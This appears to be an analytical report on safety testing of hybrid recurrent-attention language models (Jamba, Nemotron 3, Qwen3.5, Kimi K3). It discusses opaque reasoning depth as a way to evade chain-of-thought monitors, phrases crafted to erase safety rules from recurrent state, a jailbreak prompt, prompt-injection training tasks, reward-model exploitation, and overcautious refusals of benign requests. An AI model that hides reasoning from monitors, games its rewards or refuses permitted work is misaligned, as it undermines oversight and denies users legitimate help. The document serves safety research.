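*An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026), from the AI safety group Redwood Research, explains why the length of unwritten reasoning matters. Some of the worst things a model could do, such as secretly running copies of itself inside its developer's systems, probably require a plan that it develops and revises over many steps, each depending on the one before. If a model can do only a few such steps internally, it has to write the rest down, where a monitor can see them. A model that can do many steps internally could leave the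 incriminating ones out of its written reasoning.

*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026), from Google DeepMind, defines opaque serial depth as the length of the longest chain of dependent operations that does not pass through something a person can read, such as a written token. Each operation may combine at most two numbers. Adding n numbers therefore counts as log2 n steps, because a computer can add them in pairs, then add the sums in pairs, and so on.

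For Gemma 3 27B, Google's open Transformer, the upper bound is

11,322 + 20 × log2 T

for a text of T tokens. At the model's maximum length it comes to 11,662. Doubling the text adds just 20 steps, because attention reads all earlier tokens in parallel.

### Why "recurrent" overstates the depth

A recurrent layer looks much worse on this measure because its state at each token depends on its state at the previous token, all the way back to the start. Brown-Cohen and colleagues' bound for recurrent networks grows in proportion to the number of tokens, which would put a long-context hybrid far above any Transformer.

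For the recurrences in current hybrids, a shortcut exists. Write b_t for B_t x_t, the new content at token t. Two updates in a row give

h_2 = A_2 (A_1 h_0 + b_1) + b_2 = (A_2 A_1) h_0 + (A_2 b_1 + b_2)

Two successive updates combine into one of the same form, with A_2 A_1 in place of A and A_2 b_1 + b_2 in place of b. A computer can therefore merge the updates for tokens 1 and 2 while it merges those for tokens 3 and 4, and then merge the results. For 1,048,576 tokens, this takes 20 rounds. Opaque serial depth depends on the shallowest way to compute a function, so the smaller count applies even if the server runs the model one token at a time. Older recurrent networks apply a nonlinear function at every update, so two of their updates do not collapse into one, and the relevant count for them is one step per token.

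Each layer's state also stays within that layer. What layer 40 computes for one token can reach layer 40 and the layers above it at later tokens, but it can reach layer 10 only if the model outputs it as a token.

Merrill and colleagues proved in 2024 that recurrence adds little to Mamba's ability to compute step by step. Their test case gives the model a list of swaps, such as "swap ball 1 and 3, swap ball 3 and 5", and asks where a ball ended up. Transformers and Mamba can solve only problems in TC⁰, the class that circuits of fixed depth and reasonable size can solve at any input length. If TC⁰ is smaller than the next class up, NC¹, as complexity theorists widely believe, neither design can solve the swapping problem for every length with a fixed number of layers.

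Experiments supported this result. A one-layer classical recurrent network learned to track such shuffles at any length, whereas Transformers and Mamba models needed more layers as the sequences grew. Mamba often needed fewer layers than the Transformer, so the two differed in practice.

### What delta-rule layers add

The delta rule differs in that its multiplier is a full matrix, I − β k k^T, which can mix the entries of the state. Suppose the state has two entries and the key is (1, −1)/√2. With β at 1, the update replaces both entries with their average, which erases the difference between them. With β at 2, it swaps them, so the layer can follow the balls.

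Merrill, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Are Linear RNNs More Parallelizable?*, place DeltaNet in PNC¹, a larger complexity class than Mamba's. The extra power requires little added depth. For texts of 64,000 to a million tokens, they estimate the depth overhead relative to a Transformer at a factor of about 3, compared with 16 to 20 for nonlinear recurrent networks.

How much of this applies to released models depends on the range of β. Standard Gated DeltaNet limits β to values between 0 and 1. Olmo Hybrid in effect doubles it, which makes swaps possible. Qwen3-Next, Qwen3.5 and Kimi Linear do not double it, according to Merrill and colleagues' paper on Olmo Hybrid.

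The Olmo team tested the effect of the doubling by training small models on short programs that swap variables. A hybrid with the doubling stayed nearly perfect at every length, while the accuracy of one without it fell to 36.3% after 128 updates. Guessing would score 20%. When the model also had to use the result to look up a bit in a list, the hybrid without the doubling scored 57.0% and the one with it was again essentially perfect. Merrill and colleagues leave open whether the restricted layer has some other theoretical advantage over attention.

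Steifer shows that, in theory, a Qwen-style hybrid with one Gated DeltaNet layer and two attention layers can solve the bit-string task described above without written steps. The recurrent layer keeps track of odd or even, and the attention layers fetch the bit. Each bit has to appear twice in the input to get around the limit on β. A fixed-depth model with only attention needs a written scratchpad that grows as a power of the input length. Steifer assumes that both models store numbers at a fixed precision, as real ones do.

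His everyday example is an agent that has to list every event in a log that happened while a user was logged in. On a task like that, a hybrid might give the right answer without writing out any intermediate steps, while a Transformer would have to write some. However, the proof shows only that suitable weights exist, and the Olmo results without the doubling suggest that ordinary training often doesn't find them.

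### Opaque serial depth in hybrids

Sheffield and colleagues applied a version of the measure to hybrids. They count a token as readable if the model learned its meaning from human text in pretraining, even if later training has garbled the reasoning. Under this definition, Mamba and DeltaNet both raise the depth moderately, DeltaNet somewhat more than Mamba.

A rough count shows where the difference comes from. Their rule of thumb for a Transformer layer with ordinary attention is

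4 log2 d + log2 S + 17

where d is the width of the residual stream and S the length of the text. At a width of 8,192 and a million tokens, that is 52 + 20 + 17 = 89 steps. Merging two Mamba-2 updates takes about 2 steps, so 20 rounds add 40. Merging two delta-rule updates means multiplying matrices. With keys of 128 numbers that takes about 8 steps, so 20 rounds add 160, nearly twice the depth of a whole Transformer layer.

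In Sheffield and colleagues' data, Kimi K3 has significantly more depth per layer than standard Transformers. They call this "somewhat concerning" for monitoring, though probably less so than if the same depth came from stacking more layers. They project that ordinary scaling doubles the depth of frontier models every three to four years, so a single design change that doubled depth would match three to four years of scaling. But in some experimental designs, a model feeds its internal state back into its first layer instead of writing tokens, and a thousand such steps would multiply the depth by a thousand.

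Depth is also an imperfect proxy for hidden reasoning. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has no DeltaNet layers but scores very high because it repeatedly rescales sets of 16 numbers, adding about 12,200 steps. Those steps use no learned parameters and can't contain a plan. Sheffield and colleagues treat that result as a flaw in their definition, but they don't dismiss K3's score in the same way.

Developers could easily publish this figure. Brown-Cohen and colleagues released a calculator that runs in seconds and needs only the architecture, not the trained weights. Its bounds for Gemma 3 were about 28% higher than the ones they calculated by hand, and for a hybrid, users may have to add the parallel shortcut manually. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) already reports upper bounds for DiffusionGemma, a released model that also departs from the standard Transformer.

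### The case for keeping the existing tests

A sceptic can accept all of this and still see no need for new tests, because refusal, capability and agent tests measure what a model does. A hybrid that forgets a rule will break it, and a test that counts broken rules will record the failure whatever caused it. For example, as Sheffield and colleagues note, OpenAI's recent system card for GPT-6 Astra reports that the model's written reasoning is substantially harder to monitor than that of earlier models. OpenAI's tests detected this change even though its cause is still unclear.

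Hybrids can also keep a Transformer's residual stream and feed-forward layers. Developers teach refusals mostly in post-training, the stage after a model has learned to predict text, and they can reuse a Transformer's post-training recipe for a hybrid. Ai2 applied part of Olmo 3's recipe to Olmo Hybrid, with the same instruction and preference data. The only change was some extra data on calling software tools in an earlier step.

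Like hybrids, some ordinary Transformers have layers that lose early text. In Gemma 3 1B, 22 of the 26 attention layers attend only to the last 512 tokens, so they cannot directly access a rule 600 tokens back. If layers that lose early text called for a new kind of safety test, many ordinary Transformers would need it too.

This is a strong argument against separate tests for every new layer type, which would soon be outdated anyway. But it holds only if existing tests include the inputs on which the designs would behave differently. If a layer's multiplier averages 0.999, 82% of a rule remains in the state after 200 tokens but less than 0.005% after 10,000, so short prompts can't show whether a hybrid's attention layers would recover a rule that the state has lost. MiniMax had a similar problem when the usual benchmarks didn't reveal its hybrid's weakness in reasoning.

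Testing on random long documents is not enough, because the multipliers depend on the text and these documents may never contain the words that make a layer drop its state. An attacker can look for such words, which is the idea behind Le Mercier and colleagues' attack phrases. The best reason to have some architecture-specific tests is that knowing how the layer works helps a tester find a rare failure that an untargeted search would probably miss.

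Models trained the same way may behave differently, although the sceptic's assumption that they behave alike is plausible for short prompts. Software can also cause problems. The Olmo team had to choose its vLLM settings carefully before the hybrid ran stably.

On balance, the theory supports extending current tests to long and hostile texts more than replacing them. It doesn't predict how often a real hybrid would break a rule.

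### Predictions that experiments could check

1. On short prompts, a hybrid and a Transformer with the same training data and post-training should refuse harmful requests at about the same rate. A clear gap would undercut the argument from shared training.
2. If testers put a rule first and add more and more neutral text after it, a model without attention should break the rule increasingly often. A hybrid with full attention should stay close to the matched Transformer.
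3. If testers block a hybrid's attention layers from reading the rule, violations should rise sharply at long distances. If they don't, the recurrent state is preserving the rule better than the theory suggests.
4. Kimi K3.1 Pro should lose distant rules more often than Kimi K3 if its sparse attention fails to select them. Both have 69 recurrent layers, though any differences in their training would blur the comparison.
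5. Text chosen to make a layer fade or overwrite its state should cause more violations than the same amount of neutral text. The most damaging phrases should differ between Mamba-2 and delta-rule models.
6. With written reasoning switched off, a hybrid should beat a matched Transformer on tasks that combine tracking changes with looking something up, especially if its layers can swap entries. If the lead appears only in toy problems and not in realistic agent work, overseers have less reason to worry about hidden reasoning in hybrids.

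## What AI21 and NVIDIA document about Jamba and Nemotron

AI21 has published safety scores for one version of Jamba, but not the settings it used to run the model. NVIDIA has published the design and serving settings of Nemotron 3 Ultra in unusual detail, but the main model card and technical report contain no safety scores. Both companies describe safety training that would work the same way on a Transformer. None of these documents describes a safety test designed around the recurrent layers.

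### Preference training on Jamba

In its launch post for Jamba 1.5, AI21 Labs credits the "novel SSM-Transformer architecture" with better handling of long texts, higher speed and better quality. On safety, the company treats Jamba like any other language model. For example, *AI21 Jamba 1.5 Mini*, the model card for the smaller Jamba 1.5, introduces the model's limitations as inherent to neural networks.

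AI21's most detailed safety results concern Jamba 1.5a, a retrained version of Jamba 1.5 Mini. Boettcher (2025), AI21's chief AI policy officer, describes how it was made in *Jamba 1.5a*. AI21's own training had already rewarded answers that complied with its code of conduct and penalised those that human reviewers judged to violate it. AI21's partner Enkrypt AI, which sells safety testing and training, then retrained the public weights with a variant of direct preference optimisation (DPO).

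DPO learns from pairs of answers to the same prompt, one accepted and one rejected. Its standard form minimises

L = −log σ( c [ log(p(a) / p₀(a)) − log(p(r) / p₀(r)) ] )

The accepted answer is a, and the rejected answer is r. The probability the model now assigns to an answer is p, and the probability it assigned before the training is p₀. The constant c sets how strongly the comparison counts, and σ converts any number to a value between zero and one.

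At the start of training, p equals p₀, so the bracket is zero and the loss is 0.69. If training makes the accepted answer about 148 times as likely as before and the rejected answer about 148 times less likely, the bracket becomes 10 and, with c at 0.1, the loss falls to 0.31. The formula doesn't refer to layers, and a hybrid assigns probabilities to answers just as a Transformer does, so the method needs no change.

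Enkrypt red-teamed Jamba 1.5 Mini, then wrote 690 prompts targeting the weaknesses it found and added them to a general set of more than 50,000 synthetic prompts. In one published example, the prompt asks how a group would spread divisive stories about certain communities, presents the request as research, and tells the model to begin its answer with "Sure". The rejected answer complies, while the accepted answer is a stock refusal that names the forbidden category and invites a different question.

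### What Enkrypt's scores show

Enkrypt ran all the evaluations, so the scores are a vendor's account of its own work. Lower scores are better in every row. CBRN refers to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear topics.

| Category | Jamba 1.5 Mini | Jamba 1.5a | GPT-4o mini | Claude 3 Haiku | Mistral Small |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers | 61.67 | 14.44 | 39.44 | 12.78 | 60.56 |
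| Bias | 87.86 | 81.65 | 86.3 | 87.08 | 85.79 |
| CBRN | 14 | 10.33 | 8 | 7.33 | 11.83 |
| Toxicity | 13.64 | 2.73 | 2 | 0.55 | 5.45 |
| Insecure code | 78.67 | 49.78 | 24.44 | 46.67 | 79.11 |

The fall in harmful answers, from 61.67% to 14.44%, is too large to be due to chance. Boettcher doesn't give the number of prompts, but every score in that row corresponds to a whole number out of 180. If the test had 180 prompts, Jamba gave 111 harmful answers before the retraining and 26 after it. The CBRN result is less certain. Its scores fit a test of 600 prompts, which would mean harmful answers fell from 84 to 62, a difference close to what chance could produce.

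A bigger doubt is whether Enkrypt tested the model on the same kinds of attack it had trained against. Enkrypt AI's case study *Advancing safety & alignment for the Jamba model family* reports that red-teaming found 126 distinct ways the model failed. Enkrypt then ran four rounds of training, retested the model on its adversarial prompts after each round, and added training data for any new failures. Boettcher doesn't say whether the final test used prompts kept out of this loop. If it didn't, the model may do worse against attacks Enkrypt never thought of.

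The case study repeats the same figures and lists Boettcher as its author, so it does not independently confirm them. The two accounts also differ on the method. Enkrypt AI calls it reinforcement learning from human feedback, which usually involves training a separate model to score answers, while the other account calls it DPO, which does not use a separate scoring model.

Jamba's result looks better on Enkrypt's leaderboard than in the table. Jamba rose from 80th place to 11th, ahead of Claude 3 Haiku in 21st, and Boettcher presents this as beating Haiku for safe business use. But Haiku scored better in four of the five categories, and a plain average of the five would put Haiku slightly ahead, at 30.9 against Jamba's 31.8 (lower is better). The ranking therefore depends on how Enkrypt combines its tests.

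Before the retraining, Jamba 1.5 Mini gave harmful answers about as often as Mistral Small, and Cohere's Aya 23 8B scored 58.89%. Mistral Small and Aya are both Transformers, so Jamba's Mamba layers aren't needed to explain its high rate. This is weak evidence about architecture because the developers trained these models differently, but together with the success of the retraining, it fits the view that training matters more than layer type on short prompts.

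The gain in safety came with some loss of usefulness. On Arena Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests, the share of answers containing a full or partial refusal rose from 3% to 10.2%, and full refusals rose from 0.8% to 2.6%. Scores barely changed, going from 43.4 to 42.9 on Arena Hard and from 44.67 to 44.86 on the knowledge test MMLU-Pro.

Boettcher presents several of the new refusals as examples of safe behaviour, but some look like mistakes. Jamba 1.5a refused to explain how to make hydrochloric acid, a common laboratory chemical, and how one user of a Linux server could steal another's password through command-line parameters. System administrators need to understand this kind of theft to prevent it. Enkrypt's five categories include no harmless requests, so they don't measure how often the model refuses by mistake.

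Boettcher does not state the numerical precision, serving software or text lengths used in the tests, and never mentions the Mamba layers. The five categories concern the content of answers, and none is about long texts.

Hosting can also change what a test measures. According to AI21 Labs' *AI21 Jamba 1.5 Large*, Microsoft's content filter screens both prompts and answers on GitHub Models, one of the services that offer the larger Jamba 1.5 model. A tester who sent harmful requests through that service would measure the model and the filter together, but anyone who downloads the weights gets the model without the filter.

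All these figures describe a single retrained model from April 2025. Preference training changes only the model it is applied to, so a later Jamba that AI21 trained separately would need its own evaluation. Enkrypt published the retrained weights and the 690 prompts, so outsiders can repeat the comparison with new prompts and longer texts.

### NVIDIA's disclosure of design

NVIDIA names the recurrent layers throughout the Nemotron 3 family, which continues a line of hybrids that began with Nemotron-H. *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* introduced the design for all three sizes. NVIDIA (2026) lists the middle size, Nemotron 3 Super, as a "Mamba-2 + MoE + Attention hybrid" with 120 billion parameters, 12 billion of them active. NVIDIA explains in a developer blog post that the model's Mamba-2 layers handle most of the sequence processing.

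The technical report on Ultra is much more detailed, giving the dimensions of every layer type and a diagram of their order. The model has 108 layers, of which 48 appear to be mixture-of-experts layers that process each token separately. That leaves 60 for Mamba-2 and attention. If four in five of those are recurrent, as the earlier memory comparison suggested, Ultra has 48 Mamba-2 layers and 12 attention layers.

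NVIDIA also discloses training problems, which suggests that it is not hiding its architecture. Training became unstable twice, after about 8 trillion tokens and again after about 16 trillion. NVIDIA traced the first failure to low-precision arithmetic in the output layer. It never found the cause of the second, which is partly why it ended pretraining at 20 trillion tokens.

### Safety training in Nemotron 3 Ultra

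NVIDIA built Ultra's safety training on work for Super, from which it kept 45,000 safety examples whose written reasoning considers safety guidelines before the answer. It then translated them into German, Spanish, French, Japanese, Italian and Chinese. To check the translations, NVIDIA translated each one back into English and discarded those whose meaning had changed too much, which removed 10% to 15% per language. The final set has about 135,000 examples, with 45,000 in English and 15,000 in each of the other six languages.

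This set doesn't include Korean, Hindi or Brazilian Portuguese, which are also among Ultra's ten supported languages. Ultra's refusals may carry over from English to these languages, as models' refusals often do to some degree. Refusal rates for each language would show whether they do.

After this stage, NVIDIA used reinforcement learning on many kinds of tasks, including safety tasks, and trained more than ten specialist models as teachers. It trained one of them, the agentic safety teacher, to resist indirect prompt injection.

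In each training task, a user makes a harmless request that requires the agent to read a record, such as a medical chart, a CV or a support ticket. The record contains an instruction to use a different, more sensitive tool, for example to delete data or send it to an outsider. The attack succeeds if the agent calls that tool with the arguments the attacker wanted. A program can check this from the log of tool calls, so no person or other model has to judge the answer.

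NVIDIA used Nemotron 3 Super to find strong attacks on Nemotron 3 Nano. Super rewrote each hidden instruction until Nano followed it, and NVIDIA kept only the attacks that worked. Nano is a hybrid, so every attack in the set has succeeded against a hybrid. However, NVIDIA doesn't present this as a test of the recurrent layers, and a Transformer might have followed the same instructions.

The success measure captures only one kind of harm. An agent would count as having resisted if it called the sensitive tool with the wrong arguments, or if it repeated the attacker's false claims to the user without calling any tool.

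The final step transferred the teachers' skills to Ultra. Ultra wrote its own answers, a teacher rated each token by how likely the teacher was to write it, and training moved Ultra towards the teacher's choices. NVIDIA measured how much of each gap between student and teacher this closed:

recovery = (final score − score before) / (teacher's score − score before)

Ultra closed 16.9% of the gap with its teacher on Humanity's Last Exam, 67% on the web research test BrowseComp, and 172.7% on the command-line test Terminal Bench, where it overtook the teacher. The published results don't include prompt injection. Because the other results vary so widely, nobody can infer how well Ultra resists prompt injection from knowing it had a safety teacher, even if that teacher was excellent.

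NVIDIA almost certainly has the missing success rate, because it reports that the automatic check ran "during training and evaluation", and such a check is designed to produce one.

The report also describes other behaviour problems. As its models became more capable, NVIDIA saw them increasingly exploit weaknesses in the model that scored their answers. A stronger scoring model that reasons before it judges reduced the problem, but "substantial failure cases still remain". For software tasks, engineers deleted later versions of the code from the test environment and blocked downloads from GitHub so that an agent couldn't copy the correct solution. These are useful warnings to anyone who deploys Ultra, but the report doesn't give rates for how often the released model games a task.

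### What the model card and subcards report

On the main model card for Ultra, NVIDIA (2026) describes "interleaved Mamba-2 and MoE layers, along with select Attention layers". The card's list of training data includes datasets for safety, indirect prompt injection, malicious code and agent security. Its benchmark table has four headings: agentic tasks, reasoning and knowledge, chat and instruction following, and long context. Neither this table nor the results tables in the technical report include a refusal rate, jailbreak rate or prompt-injection score.

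The closest thing to a safety score is non-hallucination, from a factual test called AA-Omniscience. A model scores higher on it by declining to answer when it would otherwise be wrong. Ultra scored 78.7, the highest of the seven open models that NVIDIA compared. Qwen3.5, the other hybrid with scores in that comparison, got 7.4. Ultra had scored 4.8 after its first stage of post-training. Its layers did not change after that, so nearly all of the improvement came from further training. Layer type clearly predicts very little about a hybrid's behavior in this case, but these scores don't show whether training affects refusals of harmful requests as strongly.

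NVIDIA also publishes subcards, which are short supplementary forms on explainability, safety, bias and privacy. The main card and the technical report contain no safety score, but any of the subcards could contain one.

In the explainability subcard, NVIDIA warns that Ultra's training to follow instructions makes it "more susceptible to prompt injection and jailbreaking". It advises customers to add guardrails, because a hidden instruction on a website could otherwise lead an agent to run an attacker's code. This warning is compatible with Ultra's training against prompt injection, since the safety teacher may have undone only part of the effect of training the model to obey users. The subcard gives no success rate for these attacks, so customers can't tell how strong the guardrails need to be.

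NVIDIA attributes the weakness to instruction training rather than the Mamba-2 layers. This is plausible because models of every design follow hidden instructions, but the subcard includes no comparison that would separate the two causes.

Parts of the subcard seem to have been filled in from a template. It gives the model type as a Mamba2-Transformer hybrid, then says the model generates text "using multiple self-attention layers". Someone who relied on the subcard alone could easily miss that most of the layers that carry information between tokens are recurrent. It describes the intended users as people who work with conversational models and "image content", although Ultra handles only text. It also lists nine characteristics, including age, disability and ethnicity, across which NVIDIA tested for comparable outcomes, but gives no results.

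The main card has more evidence about bias, but only in the training data. NVIDIA examined 3,000 texts from each dataset and found that 64% to 99% didn't explicitly mention characteristics such as age, gender or ethnicity. Where texts did mention ethnicity, 43% to 44% of the mentions were of White people. NVIDIA also noticed that some of the models it used to write training data produced text that favoured particular political entities or promoted nationalist narratives, and it removed such text with keyword filters. This helps explain where bias in Ultra's answers might come from, but only tests of those answers could show whether they are biased.

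### How a server stores the recurrent state

NVIDIA's card for Ultra gives serving commands for five ready-made configurations across three serving programs. These configurations handle the model's two memories differently, so an evaluator needs to know which one is in use as well as the model's name.

| Configuration | KV cache | Recurrent state | Tokens drafted ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| vLLM, one machine | 8-bit | 16-bit, stochastic rounding | 5 |
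| vLLM, several machines | 8-bit | 16-bit, stochastic rounding | 5 |
| SGLang | 4-bit | Not set | 5 |
| TensorRT-LLM, high throughput | 8-bit | 16-bit, stochastic rounding | 3 |
| TensorRT-LLM, low latency | 8-bit | Not set | 5 |

Where a command doesn't set the precision of the state, the program uses its own default or a setting in the model's files. The card's introduction to the commands describes all of them as using a 4-bit KV cache and five drafted tokens, but only the SGLang command does. Two testers could therefore follow NVIDIA's instructions exactly and still run Ultra with its state or KV cache stored at different precisions.

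The precision matters because a recurrent layer rewrites its state at every token. Suppose one number in the state is 1.0 and the layer multiplies it by 0.9999 at each token. After 1,000 tokens it should be about 0.905. In the 16-bit format, however, the nearest number below 1.0 is about 0.9995, so ordinary rounding turns the first result, 0.9999, back into 1.0. The same thing happens at every later token, so the number stays at 1.0.

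Stochastic rounding fixes this on average. It rounds 0.9999 down to 0.9995 about one time in five and up to 1.0 the rest of the time, so the average result is exactly 0.9999. The errors are random and mostly cancel out, whereas those of ordinary rounding are all in the same direction. After 1,000 tokens the stored number is usually within about 0.01 of the correct 0.905.

In this example, ordinary rounding makes the layer retain too much old information. Rounding can also make a layer record too little new information, because an update disappears if it is much smaller than the gap between two numbers the format can represent. The first error could keep a safety rule in effect after later text should have replaced it, and the second could prevent many small pieces of evidence that a conversation had turned dangerous from adding up.

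In NVIDIA's precision tests on Nemotron 3 Super, storing the state in 16 bits with ordinary rounding lowered mean accuracy by 1.07% and made answers 9.98% longer, compared with a 32-bit state. With stochastic rounding, accuracy was 0.26% higher and answers were 0.36% longer than with the 32-bit state, differences small enough to be noise. The vLLM command has separate options for 16-bit storage and stochastic rounding, so an operator who copied only the storage option would get ordinary rounding.

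Answers grew by a tenth while accuracy fell by only a hundredth. This matters to safety testers because it shows that a setting can change how a model behaves without much effect on its scores.

A further experiment supports the idea that the errors accumulate. NVIDIA stored the state only once every eight tokens and recomputed it in between, so the state was rounded one-eighth as often. With the 8-bit floating-point format and ordinary rounding, the loss of accuracy fell to 0.46%, about a tenth of its previous size, and the extra length fell to 3.69%, about a seventh.

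The Mamba-2 weights are sensitive to compression too. While choosing a compressed format for Ultra, NVIDIA tried storing some of them in 4 bits. With one method of scaling the 4-bit values, the model kept only 84.71% of its original accuracy, compared with 98.50% when the Mamba-2 weights had 8 bits. In a separate comparison of formats, most benchmark scores barely changed, but the score on a test of reasoning over long documents fell from 64.69 to 62.25 in the most compressed version.

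NVIDIA released one compressed version of Ultra that runs differently on two generations of its chips. The newer Blackwell chips do the arithmetic in 4 bits, while the older Hopper chips keep the intermediate results at 16 bits. The scores differ by less than 1.5 points on the five benchmarks that NVIDIA reports for both.

The model card lists a context of up to one million tokens, but the standard vLLM and SGLang commands limit it to 262,144 unless the operator changes two settings. An evaluator who used those commands unchanged would not test the lengths at which the recurrent state has to compress the most.

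NVIDIA documents much of this for its capability scores, including the precision of the state in the original and the compressed model, but the main model card and the technical report give no safety scores. Enkrypt's safety scores for AI21's Jamba come without any configuration details.

NVIDIA already has most of what a better test would need. It could run its prompt-injection tasks on Ultra with a 32-bit state, a 16-bit state with ordinary rounding and a 16-bit state with stochastic rounding, and count the successful attacks under each. It could also place 1,000, 50,000 and 250,000 tokens of ordinary records between the system instruction and the hidden attack, to see whether distance widens any difference between the three state settings. Each task would need several runs because stochastic rounding involves chance. The existing automatic check could score every run.

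## What Alibaba and Moonshot document about Qwen and Kimi

Alibaba's model card and launch post for the hybrid Qwen3.5 contain no safety scores. A Stanford review found none for Qwen3 either, and Qwen3 used only attention, so Qwen3.5's recurrent layers can't explain the missing scores. Moonshot AI measured Kimi K3's ability to find and exploit software flaws, but its model card and launch post give no refusal rate or red-team result for K3.

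### What Alibaba reports for Qwen3.5

Alibaba took Qwen3.5's mix of layers from the earlier Qwen3-Next and describes it precisely enough to compare the memories of different sizes. Qwen's card for the version with 4 billion parameters lists 24 Gated DeltaNet layers and 8 attention layers, the same three-to-one ratio as in the 397B model. The recurrent states hold:

- 4B model: 24 × 32 × 128 × 128 ≈ 12.6 million numbers
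- 397B model: 45 × 64 × 128 × 128 ≈ 47.2 million numbers

Both models accept 262,144 tokens without special settings, but the small one compresses that text into about a quarter of the recurrent state. Its attention layers store 16,384 numbers per token, slightly more than the 15,360 in the large one. A test of forgetting on one size may therefore not predict the result on the other.

Qwen's card for the 397B model has 84 rows of benchmark results covering knowledge, mathematics, coding, agents, images and video. None measures refusal rate, jailbreak rate or help with weapons or cyberattacks. The closest is SecCodeBench, which tests whether a model writes secure code. Qwen3.5 scored 68.3, about the same as GPT-5.2 (68.7) and Claude 4.5 Opus (68.6). The benchmark covers flaws a model introduces by accident, so a model could score well and still write malware on request.

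Two groups of scores give indirect evidence on whether a hybrid forgets its instructions. The hybrid Qwen3.5 scored 67.6 on MultiChallenge, which tests instruction following over several turns of conversation. This was the highest score of the six models, and Kimi K2.5, which uses attention throughout, scored 62.7. The two were close on long documents, where Qwen3.5 scored 68.7 on AA-LCR and 63.2 on LongBench v2, and Kimi K2.5 scored 70.0 and 61.0. These results are evidence against any large, general loss of early text, but the tests don't involve a safety rule that an attacker wants the model to break.

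The 4B card allows a similar comparison between Alibaba's models. Qwen3-Next scored 51.7 on AA-LCR, and the attention-only Qwen3-30B-A3B scored 49.0. Both activate about 3 billion parameters per token, though Qwen3-Next has far more in total. Alibaba has already published capability scores for models from before and after its design change, so refusal rates would be a small addition.

In its launch post, Alibaba Cloud credits most of Qwen3.5's post-training gains to reinforcement learning on "virtually all RL tasks and environments we could conceive". It doesn't say whether any of those tasks involved refusing a request or resisting prompt injection. It illustrates the gains with five agent benchmarks, all of which reward completing a task, and promises more results in a technical report, where safety scores would naturally go. The post's only reference to alignment is a hope that future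 agents will pursue "multi-day objectives with human-aligned judgment".

### How Qwen3.5's settings could affect a safety test

Qwen's card gives commands for running the model that install SGLang from its current development branch and vLLM from a nightly build, so two testers who follow the card a month apart could run different code. The card also doesn't specify the precision of the recurrent state. NVIDIA found in experiments with Nemotron 3 Super that this setting can change accuracy and the length of answers.

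For contexts longer than 262,144 tokens, Qwen recommends YaRN, which rescales the rotary embeddings that the attention layers use to mark position. A factor of 4 extends the limit to 1,048,576 tokens. The common open-source programs apply the same factor to every text, however short, and Qwen warns in the model card that this may hurt performance on short texts. In Qwen3.5, the rescaling directly changes a quarter of the numbers in each attention query and key, but it doesn't directly change the recurrent layers.

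This matters when testing the model through Alibaba's own service, because the hosted version, Qwen3.5-Plus, accepts a million tokens by default and the downloaded model does not. If Alibaba applies the same fixed rescaling on its servers, the attention layers would process even a one-sentence harmful request slightly differently in the two versions. The effect on refusals could well be negligible, but a tester would have to run both versions to measure it.

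The software around an agent can matter more than either setting. On BrowseComp, a web research test, Qwen3.5 scored 69.0 when the software deleted old tool responses once they passed a length limit, and 78.6 with a different strategy that DeepSeek and Moonshot also use. Deleting an old web page could also remove an attacker's hidden instruction before the agent acts on it. A report of a prompt-injection score would therefore need to include how the software manages the agent's history.

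Alibaba's capability scores vary between documents. On SLAKE, a medical image test, the launch post gives the older Qwen3-VL model 54.7 and the model card gives it 72.5. Alibaba doesn't explain the difference in either document. The discrepancy doesn't concern safety, but it is a good reason to record the source document and date for each score.

### Alibaba's reporting before the switch

If Alibaba had published safety results for its attention-only models and stopped when it adopted recurrent layers, the new design could plausibly explain the change. The *Alibaba Transparency Report* is an outside assessment of what Alibaba disclosed about Qwen3, an attention-only model. It is part of the December 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, and gives one point or none for each type of information a developer might disclose.

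Stanford CRFM gave Qwen3 both points for describing its architecture and one for publishing capability results. It awarded the second architecture point because Alibaba released a configuration file detailed enough for someone else to build the model. Qwen3 scored zero on the next 12 indicators that concern risk, safeguards and release. Stanford CRFM found no list of the risks Alibaba considered, no measurements of those risks, no named outside tester and no threshold at which Alibaba would delay a release.

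The table sets those findings beside the card and launch post for Qwen3.5.

| Disclosure | Qwen3 (attention only) | Qwen3.5 (hybrid) |
|---|---|---|
| Detailed layer design | Yes | Yes |
| Capability scores | Yes | Yes |
| Measured safety results | No | No |
| Safety training and its effect | No | No |
| Outside safety testing before release | No | No |
| Risk thresholds for release | No | No |
| Numerical precision on Alibaba's cloud | No | No |

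The index measures disclosure, so a zero doesn't mean that Alibaba did no safety work. A developer can earn the point for risk thresholds by stating that it has none. According to its technical report on Qwen3, Alibaba labelled more than 30 trillion tokens of training text for qualities that included safety, but those labels don't show how often the finished model refuses harmful requests.

Alibaba's reporting had declined in at least one respect before Qwen3.5. For Qwen2, Alibaba measured how much its test questions overlapped with the training data, because such overlap can inflate scores. Stanford CRFM found no such measurement for Qwen3. Both models use attention alone, so recurrent layers were not the reason for the change.

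Alibaba had no published set of safety tests to adapt to the new architecture, which weakens the claim that its safety reporting failed to adapt. The practical problem may be worse, because a test designed for recurrent layers is most useful alongside an ordinary refusal test, and the model card and launch post contain neither. The comparison would change if Alibaba's technical report on Qwen3.5 or its documents for later hybrids such as Qwen4 included safety results.

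### What Moonshot reports for Kimi K3

Moonshot's model card for K3 lists how many layers of each type the model has and gives 45 rows of benchmark results, but has no section on safety or limitations. It also omits the dimensions of the recurrent state, so readers can't calculate the size of K3's memory from the card alone, as they can from Qwen3.5's.

The technical report describes one change to the recurrent layers that could matter for safety. ArXivIQ, a newsletter that summarises research papers, explains it in *Kimi K3: Open Frontier Intelligence* (2026). A channel of the memory keeps a fraction α of its content at each token, where

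α = exp(g), with g between −5 and 0

Kimi Linear, the smaller model that introduced these layers, had no lower limit on g. With the limit, α can't fall below about 0.0067, so at least 0.67% of a channel's content survives the fading at any one token. After two tokens at the limit, 0.0045% remains. Oratis, which publishes research notes on the report, explains that Moonshot added the limit to speed up the calculation on graphics chips. As a side effect, a single token can no longer clear a channel completely by fading it. But a phrase of two or three tokens nearly can, and the delta rule can also overwrite individual entries, so the limit is probably a weak defence against phrases designed to erase the state.

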